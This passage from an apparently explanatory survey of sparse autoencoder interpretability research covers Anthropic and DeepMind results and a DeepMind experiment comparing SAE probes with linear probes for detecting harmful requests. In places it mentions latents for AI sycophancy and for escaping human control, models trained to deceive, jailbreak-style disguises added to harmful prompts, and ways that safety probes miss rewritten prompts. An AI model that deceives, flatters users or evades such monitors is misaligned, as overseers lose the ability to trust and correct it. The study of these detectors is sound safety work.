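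A lack of theory is a less convincing explanation, because Arora and colleagues had developed a theory for word vectors. But nobody had yet given a reason to expect that theory to hold for a transformer's activations, which change with every sentence.

Labelling factors by hand was slow, but Zhang and colleagues did it for 1,000 of them. The need for hand labelling probably didn't stop anyone from studying word embeddings, though it would have ruled out dictionaries a hundred times larger.

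No one had shown that the directions affect what a model does, either. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many studies of single neurons in the same period did check their findings by intervening on the network, so the evidence for dictionary learning was weaker. But most work on probes also lacked such checks, and probes became very popular. The lack of causal evidence may have made the early results less persuasive, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they were little used.

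### Superposition gives the method a purpose

Earlier work had used dictionary learning to make vectors readable. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues presented it as a possible solution to a specific obstacle, polysemantic neurons. If superposition makes neurons polysemantic, undoing it should reveal the features. *Toy Models of Superposition* listed three ways to do this: train models without superposition, apply dictionary learning to models with it, or combine the two.

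The Anthropic team tried all three. To prevent superposition, they trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. Features could not overlap in these models, but the neurons still had mixed meanings, as the four-feature example of Bricken and colleagues would predict. Classic dictionary-learning algorithms overfitted, meaning that they picked up accidental patterns in the data. The team settled on the sparse autoencoder partly because the alternatives had failed.

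Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already published an interim report on SAEs in December 2022. They first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true directions and could check whether the SAEs found them. They then trained SAEs on a small transformer and obtained more directions than the layer had dimensions. Bricken and colleagues credit them with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still treating the approach as one of several.

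Others built on the report within months, mostly in forum posts. Cunningham, Smith and Huben partly replicated it. Smith then trained an SAE on one layer of neurons in a six-layer model and found latents including one that detected dollar signs in mathematical typesetting code. He next moved to the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output. There he found latents for German text and for words in title case, along with many that each responded to a single token.

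Labelling also became much easier in 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in the older language model GPT-2 XL and gave each description an auto-interpretability score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues applied the technique to the six-layer model, and the latents scored substantially higher than the neurons.

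Researchers could now use a language model to label more latents than any team of people could read, which removed a practical limit on dictionary size. Doubts remained about whether the labels were right. In 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to find a meaning for a latent they had thought uninterpretable, but they still advised caution because automatic labels may contain systematic biases.

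### What the Anthropic paper of October 2023 added

Bricken and colleagues chose a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, about the smallest model that nobody could explain. They trained it on 100 billion tokens and collected 8 billion activations from its neurons, over 500,000 times as many examples as SPINE had learned from. They then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on these activations.

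With more data, the latents seemed sharper and easier to interpret, although this was the researchers' subjective impression. Some latents stopped firing during training and so wasted space in the dictionary. The researchers periodically checked for these dead latents and reset each one to respond to an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations and gets no information about how a latent affects the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use the output as an independent check. Their latent for Arabic script passed this check because it made Arabic characters more likely to come next.

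They also addressed the complaint that sparse methods give different results each time. They trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the closest match to each latent of the first SAE. The median correlation between the activity of a latent and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The matched latents were less similar in their effects on the next token. The activity of the two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on each possible token had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair fired on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*. Their activity had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated.

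Bricken and colleagues argue that most of this disagreement is harmless. Both journal latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in a citation. Their effects differ on thousands of other tokens, but the model already assigns those tokens low probability, so the differences hardly matter. When the researchers counted only the effects on tokens that actually came next, agreement was much better. This is stronger evidence of stability than the work on word embeddings had produced, but the two transformers had the same design and training data, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that agreement under these conditions is a minimum requirement.

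The latents also made some of the model's behaviour easy to follow. In one of the smaller dictionaries, one latent fires on words in capital letters and another on underscores. Each makes the tokens that activate the other more likely to come next, and together they produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Examples like this suggested that researchers might eventually explain a whole model as interactions between latents.

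Larger dictionaries added new concepts but also divided existing ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In the larger dictionaries they found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The sparsity penalty could be responsible, since activating one latent for "the" in physics is sparser than activating two, one for "the" and one for physics. Bricken and colleagues thought the model itself probably makes the distinction to some extent, because different nouns are likely to follow "the" in each field.

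### The rush to scale in 2024

SAEs soon became the main focus of several well-funded teams. Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had hired 10 people during 2023 and now had 17. The same update included scaling laws for dictionary learning, which help researchers decide how to use a given amount of computing power on an SAE. At Google DeepMind, the interpretability team's two main goals in 2024 were to train SAEs on larger models and to study how SAEs work.

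In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with up to 34 million latents. To promote the work, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge because the latent for it had been turned up. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 followed in June.

Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. According to Potts, training it took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (over 22 million gigabytes) of activations. He estimates that the training alone would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 at commercial rates. Few university groups could have paid for that, so the free release let many more people study SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues later used Gemma Scope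 for their critical tests.

According to Potts, people equated interpretability with SAEs from late May 2024 to late March 2025. He often met junior researchers who could not imagine another approach. In August 2024 he objected publicly that SAEs had no record of practical success that would justify dropping the alternatives.

The literature of the time mostly supports him. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and listed three: removing bias from a classifier, finding unwanted features in a model that scores answers, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single example, and not all compared SAEs with strong alternatives. There were also few negative results. Researchers had hardly tested SAEs on practical tasks, so the evidence did not show that they failed either.

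Before Anthropic published its SAE results for Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper made ten predictions about the paper. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he judged that only the first three had come true. The paper gave proofs of concept for useful tasks, but it did not show that SAEs could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. He complained of hand-picked examples and missing baselines, and wondered whether Anthropic was using the research to look more responsible than it was. One reader replied that it was important to know whether the method still worked on a large model, and that only a company like Anthropic could run that experiment. Both points are fair. The paper showed that SAEs could be trained at that scale and produce many readable latents, but not that they were the best tool for any particular task.

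If practical results don't explain why the revival was so fast, other causes must. The superposition hypothesis gave researchers a reason to expect SAEs to work, language models could label the latents, and companies could pay for the training. The field was also growing, and agarriga gives much of the credit to Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's team and mentored many young researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention millions of dollars in grants from charities concerned with AI risk. Which of these causes mattered most is a matter of judgement, but NLP researchers in the 2010s had almost none of them.

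### A complete list of concepts

Safety researchers wanted to know everything that a model represents, because they would need this to show that it has no dangerous concept of any kind. Probes could not provide this, because they look for one chosen concept at a time.

People cannot examine a model's possible activations one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues saw decomposition as the solution. If every activation is a sum of parts from one fixed list, and each part can be understood separately, then people only have to understand the list. They could search it for parts that represent concepts such as deceiving the user, watch for those parts while the model runs, and perhaps turn them off. If the list were complete and contained no such parts, that would be evidence that the model was safe in this respect. Elhage and colleagues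 had described this hope in 2022, and it became known as enumerative safety.

The results for Claude 3 Sonnet made the idea look less remote. They included latents for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for AI systems that escape human control. But finding some dangerous concepts is much easier than showing that no others exist. An SAE has a preset number of latents, and Potts points out that a concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model. It could be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

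A latent would also have to fire whenever its concept is present. One reader of *EIS XIII* looked at passages that only weakly activated the latent for dangerous AI, expecting them to be mostly unrelated to the subject. At least one was about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. If clear examples can score so low, a threshold low enough to catch them all will also raise many false alarms.

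Feature splitting also means there may be no single complete list of features. Bricken and colleagues accepted that the "correct number of features" might not be a meaningful idea. They suggested that dictionaries could still be useful, because dictionaries of different sizes could show the same features in more or less detail. A search for deception could then use a coarse dictionary if deception appeared in it, but nobody had shown that it would.

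Some public claims went far beyond what the researchers had said. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the problem of understanding how AI models reach their outputs, and several prominent people signed a letter to President Biden making the same claim. Casper partly blamed Anthropic's publicity. Readers of his essay replied that Anthropic had always said much remained to be done, and that two people connected with these statements had since admitted the claim was false.

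Another reader took the aim of enumerative safety seriously but thought it would need much better technology and more precise results, and saw more promise in less ambitious goals. Bricken and colleagues had also listed several of these, such as monitoring a model for one specific feature or changing its behaviour predictably. Researchers could test these uses without a complete list of features, and could compare SAEs with existing linear probes and simple steering vectors.

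## What did Google DeepMind test in 2025, and what did it conclude?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a blog post of results that they did not think would make a paper but that others might find useful. The main experiment compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and its result contributed to the team's decision to stop prioritizing basic research on SAEs.

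### Why the team chose a practical test

The team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without a good way to tell how well they worked, because nobody knows a language model's true features. Smith and colleagues were confident that SAEs find much more structure than chance would produce. But they thought that if someone typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, many of the latents that fired would not fit a clear description.

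The implications for SAEs depend on what researchers want from them. Some hope to find the set of concepts a model really uses. Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were far from this goal, and they were not sure such a set exists. Others would settle for a rough understanding that let them do something useful, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, and an approximate method might be enough for that.

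The team reasoned that if SAEs will one day serve such ambitious aims, they should make something new possible today. It therefore looked for a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, could be scored objectively, and seemed likely to favor SAEs. The team hoped SAEs would beat the simpler method, but it would also have been encouraged if they came close while working in a clearly different way.

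This argument assumes that any method that will eventually be very useful already has some smaller use. The assumption doesn't hold for enumerative safety, which needs a complete list of concepts. But the team was no longer counting on getting a complete list, and the assumption is reasonable for looser aims. Even Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who criticised the experiment, agreed that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague version of it should be useful already.

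### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to decide whether a user's prompt asked for something harmful. The label did not depend on the model's response.

The team trained on harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution test used AdvBench (another set of harmful requests), a dataset that includes harmless prompts that models often refuse because they sound toxic, and internal chat data.

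Smith and colleagues then made the task harder by disguising both harmful and harmless prompts. They added text to some harmful requests to get them past the model's safeguards, and they made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by asking only for a simple operation on the text, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution set used different disguises from the training set, and where disguises varied in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

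The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably. A prompt has one activation per token, so the team needed a way to get a single classification for the whole prompt. They tried taking the highest value across all tokens and using only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. The highest value generally worked slightly better. The team suspected that the model gathers information about the whole prompt at that final token.

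Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do better than linear probes out of distribution. They did not expect this on the training distribution, because linear probes learn from labels and SAEs don't. A linear probe can pick up many small patterns that happen to separate HarmBench from Alpaca. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the most important concepts, such as danger or violence, which should still matter in new prompts.

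The first results were disappointing, and the team wondered whether its SAEs suited the task. It had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies, so they might lack latents for concepts that matter mainly in conversations. The team trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned existing ones on it. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used fine-tuning, which was quicker. Resetting some latents to make room for new concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data.

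### Linear probes did better, especially on new prompts

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Its success surprised the team nearly as much as the SAEs' failure, because harmful intent seems like a complicated concept. Smith and colleagues suggested that developers could already use linear probes to monitor advanced models cheaply for unsafe behaviour.

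Single latents did clearly worse. Even the best one could not fit the training set, although the best latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe in some out-of-distribution tests.

Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. These sparse SAE probes also did well on the validation set, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution, where the linear probe's performance barely fell. The team had predicted the opposite. Choosing latents by comparing their average values worked about as well as choosing them with a sparsity penalty. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

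In another test, the team trained an ordinary linear probe on an SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, instead of on only a few latents. The table shows how much worse this probe performed than one trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training set | Same sources, new examples | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

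If these losses are in AUROC, like the linear probe's scores, then a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one about 5% of the time out of distribution with Gemma Scope's reconstructions, compared with about 0.1% with the original activations. The loss is over 25 times smaller on new examples from the training sources. The reconstructions apparently keep enough information to tell HarmBench from Alpaca, but lose some of the information that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones more generally.

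These results cover one concept at one layer of one model. Smith and colleagues also warned that their setup may have been too noisy to show differences between kinds of fine-tuning. Noise is unlikely to explain the main result, because both the sparse probes and the probes on reconstructions performed worse out of distribution.

### Four possible explanations

A probe that does well on its training set may have learned accidents of those particular examples. It may have learned patterns that hold throughout HarmBench and Alpaca but nowhere else, such as a difference in formatting. Or it may have learned what harmful requests have in common everywhere. Accidents can't explain the results here, since both kinds of probe did well on new examples from the same sources. The SAE probes must have relied more on patterns specific to those sources. Smith and colleagues offered four possible reasons:

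- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. In that case a sparse probe would struggle even with a perfect SAE.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE has not learned the relevant concepts cleanly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The dictionary may contain misleading patterns as well as genuine ones, which gives a sparse probe no reason to prefer the genuine ones.

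Better training might fix unclean or missing latents, so they would be a flaw in current SAEs rather than in the method. If the dictionary also contains misleading patterns, the problem is in how the probe chooses latents, and a person could remove the suspicious ones. The team had in effect already done this when it used SAE latents to spot formatting differences between the datasets and then removed those differences, which also helped the linear probe.

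The result would count against SAEs in general only if harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts. Even then, how much it counts would depend on what the SAE is for. A perfect SAE would correctly show that the model has no simple concept of harmful intent, which is useful to know about the model but doesn't help detect harmful prompts. Smith and colleagues also considered that harmful intent might be vague, with a meaning that depends on who writes the labelling rules, but that would make it hard to explain why a linear probe trained on one group of datasets worked so well on another.

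The team guessed that several of these explanations were true and said that it was hard to draw a clear conclusion. But its results suggest that flaws in the SAEs caused at least part of the gap. The probe on reconstructions lost performance out of distribution even though it could use any number of latents, so it should not have suffered merely because harmful intent involves many concepts. The gains from chat fine-tuning also suggest that the SAEs were flawed. Neither result rules out that a perfect SAE would also have fallen short.

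### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs probably would not transform interpretability soon and "plausibly never will". They extended this conclusion to related methods such as transcoders, which use sparse latents to imitate part of a model's computation. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, since investing so heavily made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to improve everything else in interpretability. They did not say that SAEs were useless or that people should stop working on them.

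The team called the probing experiment disheartening but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, listed his reasons for the change in an exchange on X that Marks copied into the comments on the post. Several attempts to use SAEs for practical tasks had failed, including work by other groups on probing, unlearning and steering. SAEs also had many known flaws, such as feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept may fail to fire where a more specific latent takes over. Nanda found that the few successes were in niche or contrived tasks, or in discovering things nobody had specified in advance. He argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

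Members of Nanda's team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result, and he admitted that it was awkward to present the result alongside the broader change of mind. A flaw in the experiment would therefore weaken the case for the decision but not overturn it.

Smith and colleagues wrote in the post that they might return to SAE research if they found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on some of the method's core problems. They did not say how much progress would be enough, so people could easily disagree about whether these conditions have been met. They gave the Matryoshka SAE as an encouraging example. It makes a fairly small change to the training loss and seems to reduce feature absorption substantially.

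In the meantime, the team planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models. It explained its new approach more fully in a December 2025 essay. It would keep SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour that nobody can explain.

Smith and colleagues advised people still working on SAEs to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They thought a good project would be to pick a known flaw, work out why it occurs, change the method and check that the flaw has shrunk. They also thought it would be useful to train SAEs with less compute, even if this made them somewhat worse.

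### A repair for latents that fire too often

The post contains one project of the kind it recommends. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both tend to have some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. Smith and colleagues traced this to the sparsity penalty. If ω_i is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, then the standard penalty for a JumpReLU SAE is proportional to the sum of all the ω_i. It makes no difference to this sum whether two latents each fire on 10% of tokens, or one fires on 19% and the other on 1%. The team replaced the sum with

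ω₁(1 + ω₁/ω₀) + ω₂(1 + ω₂/ω₀) + …

where ω₀ is a constant that the researcher picks. With ω₀ = 0.1, the two equally frequent latents now cost 0.40 and the unequal pair costs 0.56, so training discourages very frequent latents.

The new penalty removed most of these latents while making reconstruction only slightly worse. Average auto-interpretability scores over all latents showed no clear pattern, but when the team gave more weight to latents that fire more often, the penalty had a neutral or positive effect on the scores.

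Smith and colleagues recommended looking at the weighted score too, because the ordinary average can be badly misleading. They imagined an SAE in which a few unreadable latents do all the reconstruction, while a huge number of others each respond to one pair of words. The average would be excellent because almost every latent would be easy to describe, even though nobody could interpret the ones that do the reconstruction.

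The team did not claim that their repair was an improvement overall. The frequent latents might represent something real that nobody has understood yet, and the new penalty might just split each unreadable latent into several rarer, equally unreadable ones. They had not tested the modified SAEs on any practical task.

### Could an SAE have won?

The linear probe had an out-of-distribution AUROC of 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE probe to do better. The experiment could therefore show that SAE probes were worse or about as good, but it could hardly confirm the prediction that they would generalise better. A fair test of that prediction needs a task on which linear probes generalise badly.

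The ceiling doesn't explain why the SAE probes did worse, though. They could still have come close to the linear probe, and the team had said in advance that it would count that as a good sign. Nanda said afterwards that he would have been happy with slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

It is also unclear how robust the linear probe was. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful prompts on seven models, using some of the same datasets as DeepMind. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the training sources, but when trained on other harmful data, they caught fewer than half of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe flagged about 10% of the harmless instructions in a new dataset but none of the harmful requests from HarmBench. AUROC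 does not depend on the cut-off, so it can look better than accuracy on new data, but changing the cut-off would not fully repair that probe.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten prompts as harmful. On the original datasets, classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate. The probes had apparently learned the typical wording of harmful prompts more than harmfulness.

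The probe that Smith and colleagues trained at DeepMind probably did better partly because its training data included disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts with harmful-looking text. A probe that relied only on alarming words would have failed on those. Smith and colleagues also used layer 20, while Wang and colleagues mostly used the last layer. But the out-of-distribution set may not have been very different from the training set. Both included harmless prompts that asked for a simple operation on a harmful text, so a probe could have learned to recognise that kind of request. Smith and colleagues warned against drawing confident conclusions about other settings.

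A harder test would not necessarily have favoured SAEs. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known concepts and kept certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. On those combinations, with up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was 83% accurate, while a probe that used classic dictionary learning reached 92%. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size, even though the dictionary learning result showed that it could be beaten.

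### A human concept or the model's own?

A reader of Smith and colleagues' post argued that the task was unfair to SAEs because it started from a concept that people had defined. Suppose the model's own concept of harm matches the dataset labels in almost every case. An SAE that captured this concept perfectly would still get some labels wrong. A linear probe trained on the labels would learn the human concept instead, and could get those examples right even if the model never used the direction the probe found.

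The reader thought interpretability researchers should care more about the model's notion because it would better predict what the model will do. They suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

This objection is a good reason not to judge how well SAEs describe a model by this result, but it is a weaker defence of their practical value. Developers who want to block harmful requests need to detect what people consider harmful. If SAEs can't do this because the model has no such concept, they still fail at the task. Nanda said that a method justified by its usefulness should help with tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one of them.

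SAEs might again do worse than a linear probe on the suggested test. Researchers could record which requests the model refuses and train the probe to predict refusals. The probe would again have labels for exactly what it is meant to detect.

### Can a linear probe do everything an SAE probe can?

The same reader made the more technical objection that latents contain less information than the activation they come from, and that SAEs are "basically linear". If so, an SAE probe should be able to learn only a subset of what a linear probe can, and could never outperform one.

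The point about information is largely right, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for SAEs' poor results at detecting known concepts. But a linear probe can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract, so a method that starts with less information can still do better if it puts the relevant part into a usable form.

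The claim about subsets is true for a probe that uses a single latent from a JumpReLU SAE, the kind in Gemma Scope. Such a latent fires above a given level exactly when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds some cut-off, so a linear probe with the same weights and cut-off would classify every input the same way.

The claim is false with several latents. In the earlier example, red, green and blue are three directions 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero. A linear probe trained to detect whether any colour is present must therefore give them contributions that also add up to zero. At least one colour then scores no higher than an empty input, and the probe misses it. An SAE probe can add the three latents, which gives 1 for each single colour and 0 for an empty input, because ReLU has removed the negative values that would have cancelled the positive one.

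So an SAE probe can compute some things that a linear probe can't, and the reverse is also true when the SAE probe is limited to a few latents. This doesn't establish how much using an SAE probe helps in practice.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing features as directions and reading them with linear probes. If at most k of m features are active at once, a suitable nonlinear method can recover them from a space of roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, while linear probes need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. If the unknown constants in both formulas are taken as 1, the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and linear probes need about 20,000. The activations of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, which is between the two.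 A large language model could therefore store many concepts that a good nonlinear method could read and linear probes could not.

Current SAEs probably gain little from this. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding an offset and a nonlinear function to each linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features it can read. An SAE encoder computes each latent this way. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also describes existing encoders as nearly linear, and replaces their single step with five repeated ones. The reader's objection is wrong about what is possible, but it fairly describes the disadvantage SAEs had in the DeepMind experiment.

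### Should even an ideal SAE win?

After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become "a lot more confused" about whether even an optimal SAE should generalise better than a linear probe. Their prediction had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and they had no independent evidence for that assumption.

An ideal dictionary did win in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on artificial data. When they gave a solver the true directions, a probe on the resulting values was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts, even with 10,000 concepts. But the label in these experiments depended on a single true concept, which is the most favourable case for sparse methods, and the values came from a solver instead of an SAE's one-step encoder. Nobody has run the equivalent test on real text, because no public benchmark holds back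 known combinations of concepts.

Marks doubted that the experiment had tested SAEs at all. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, he would not necessarily expect a sparse probe to generalise much better than a linear one. He thought the team had instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He valued the negative result as evidence about the limits of interpretability more generally. Nanda disagreed, because he thought a complete and clear decomposition into concepts should have done better on this task.

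Marks has the stronger argument about what the sparse probes can show, since Smith and colleagues came to doubt the link between a good SAE and good generalisation. But his objection does not cover the reconstructions. If the decomposition had been complete, it would have reproduced the activations, and a linear probe on the reconstructions would not have lost 0.048.

Marks also proposed a fairer test. In the DeepMind experiment, an automatic procedure chose the probe's latents without using their meanings. Marks would have a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had earlier done something similar with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. Removing latents related to gender reduced its bias without any labelled examples of gender, but this was less impressive once deleting gendered words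 from the text proved to work well too. Marks still thought the approach could help where people know which concept a classifier should ignore but have no data that isolates it. The DeepMind team had plenty of labels for harmful intent, so its experiment did not test this use.

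## Do simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting and steering known concepts?

Google DeepMind's experiment covered only one concept, and linear probes already detected it almost perfectly. Other researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts. Some tried to detect a concept in a text, and others tried to steer a model towards it. In both cases, somebody has already named the concept, so the simpler methods can learn from examples of it.

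### Detection on 113 datasets

The broadest test of detection appeared a month before DeepMind's blog post. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a tweet is happy, whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The probes used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. The study was not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

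The researchers trained five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe), decision trees and small neural networks. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents. Comparing the highest test scores would have favoured whichever side had more attempts, so they simulated a practitioner who trains every available probe, keeps the one that does best on validation examples, and then uses it on new ones. They did this with only the ordinary probes, then again with SAE probes added. The difference in AUROC on the new examples measures how much SAE probes help someone who already has the other methods.

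With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC fell slightly. This did not surprise Kantamneni and colleagues, because an ordinary probe with plenty of good data can find the right direction by itself. They expected SAE probes to be more useful when the data were poor, so they tried four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
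- Class imbalance: between 5% and 95% of the examples had the concept.
- Label noise: the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- Shifted data: the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, on eight datasets.

With scarce or unbalanced data, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average AUROC did not meaningfully improve in any setting. The SAE probes often scored best on the validation examples but were no better on new ones. With noisy labels or shifted data, the validation examples are misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted data.

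Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every dataset because ordinary probes did best there, which may have favoured those probes. If a concept is spread over many latents at layer 20 but concentrated in a few at another layer, using layer 20 would hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than one that can use the whole activation. But this seems unlikely to explain the lack of any average benefit from sparse autoencoders across so many datasets and conditions.

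### Why SAE probes did worse on shifted data

Smith and colleagues had suggested that an SAE probe might rely on misleading latents, or the SAE might not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for both problems in three tasks on which SAE probes generalised badly. For each task, they took the eight latents that differed most between the two groups of training examples. One language model described the latents, and another ranked them by relevance, with instructions to rank any that looked misleading lower. Marks later proposed a similar test, but with a person doing the job given here to a language model.

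Removing low-ranked latents raised AUROC on two of the three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by changing the data, so misleading latents were not the main problem.

The better explanation was that even relevant latents did not generalize. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not show this, so a person choosing latents by their descriptions would have kept it.

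### Early gains that shrank against better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues also found several results that at first seemed to favour SAEs. One involved CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the sentences in question really were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from the original label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the latent was far more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels.

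But logistic regression could find the labelling errors too. When the researchers looked at sentences that it classified as ungrammatical despite their labels, most of these were also ungrammatical. The latent's higher accuracy on mislabelled sentences is also less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that follows the labels less closely has an advantage where the labels are wrong. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on all the sentences together, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones.

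Another dataset contained texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE latent separated them with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. The researchers then noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later found the same clue with logistic regression, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. The SAE had made the problem easier to spot because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents.

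Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (2024) describes classifiers meant to detect misuse of biology. They used max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each SAE latent reaches in a text. For comparison, the team trained a probe on raw activations, with each entry max-pooled in the same way. On synthetic data, the latents did about as well as the raw activations, or perhaps slightly better. The SAE had an advantage because the team had included extra biology text in its training data. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

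Max-pooling suits latents much better than raw activations. If a latent stands for a concept, its highest value shows whether the concept appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of an activation vector usually doesn't stand for a concept. Taking the maximum of each entry also combines numbers from different tokens into a vector that the model never computed. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that max-pooling raw activations works poorly as a baseline.

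They then tried max-pooled latents themselves, on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes had beaten ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. With max-pooling, this rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes could still see only the last token, so the researchers gave them a way to use the whole text as well. The new probe learns two directions, q and v. For a text with activations x₁ to x_n, its score is

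w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + … + w_n(x_n · v),

where the weights w add up to 1 and each w_t is proportional to exp(x_t · q). The direction q determines which tokens matter, and v detects the concept in them. Once this probe was available, SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. That is still more than 2.2%, so part of the gain from max-pooling may be real.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported that SAE probes beat ordinary probes. This result may have the same explanation. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the SAE probes used all the latents from every token, while the ordinary probes used only one token. Gallifant and colleagues also reduced each latent's value to on or off, but Kantamneni and colleagues tried this and found no significant benefit.

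Kantamneni and colleagues did not regard their study as a rejection of SAEs in general. They chose probing because it is useful and hard to fake. But like Smith and colleagues, they doubted that even a perfect set of features would give a large advantage.

### Personal data at Rakuten

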